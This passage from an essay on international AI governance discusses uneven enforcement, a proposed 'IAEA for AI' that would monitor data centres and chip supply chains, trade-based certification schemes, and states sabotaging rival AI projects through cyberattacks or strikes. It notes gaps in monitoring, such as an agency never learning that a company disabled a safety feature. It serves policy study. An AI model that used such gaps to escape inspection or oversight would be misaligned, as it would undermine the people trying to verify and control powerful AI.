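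Enforcement is uneven when officials act on some breaches and ignore similar ones. Russia and China can shield Iran at the Security Council, and the United States can shield Israel, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At home, the June order covered only Anthropic's models, although rivals' models found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. Without published criteria, outsiders can't judge whether the difference was justified. Unequal treatment lowers *q* for those it favours and lets everyone else cite unfairness when they refuse an inspection.

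### An international AI agency

Several proposals would have a new international body carry out inspections. Brundage supports an "IAEA for AI" with access to data centres and chip supply chains. It could check that chips aren't going missing and audit the most powerful models against minimum standards. He thinks the chip supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips, and another, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce them. The agency would also need a reputation for neutrality so that rival governments would believe its findings.

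Brundage doubts that such an agency could settle a crisis by itself. Hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings on Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. The governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is hard for inspectors to verify. He expects a similar "last mile" problem in AI. An agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest, and it might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature that slowed down research.

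Wasil and colleagues found that the IAEA and the OPCW attract members by helping them with peaceful nuclear power and chemistry. An AI agency could likewise offer members access to safe models or computing power, and withdraw it from a state that cheated. Losing access would matter to most countries, but it would matter little to the United States or China, which have their own models and computing power.

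Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade restrictions to bypass the Security Council. An international organisation would certify whether each country's AI regulation meets an agreed standard. Member states would ban by law the import of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries and the sale of chips to those countries. A single veto could not stop this penalty, because each member's customs officers would apply it. The penalty has the same weakness with large economies, whose trading partners might look for reasons not to apply it.

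Between the two leading AI powers, the most likely penalty is that the other side stops complying too. That threat kept the US-Russian limits in place for decades, because neither side could gain a decisive lead before the other responded. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to go further and sabotage a rival's AI project if they fear it will bring lasting dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. An inspection agency could make such attacks less likely by showing that a suspected project was harmless. But if its inspectors confirmed the suspicion, they would give the other state a reason to attack, and the agency would have no milder penalty of its own to offer.
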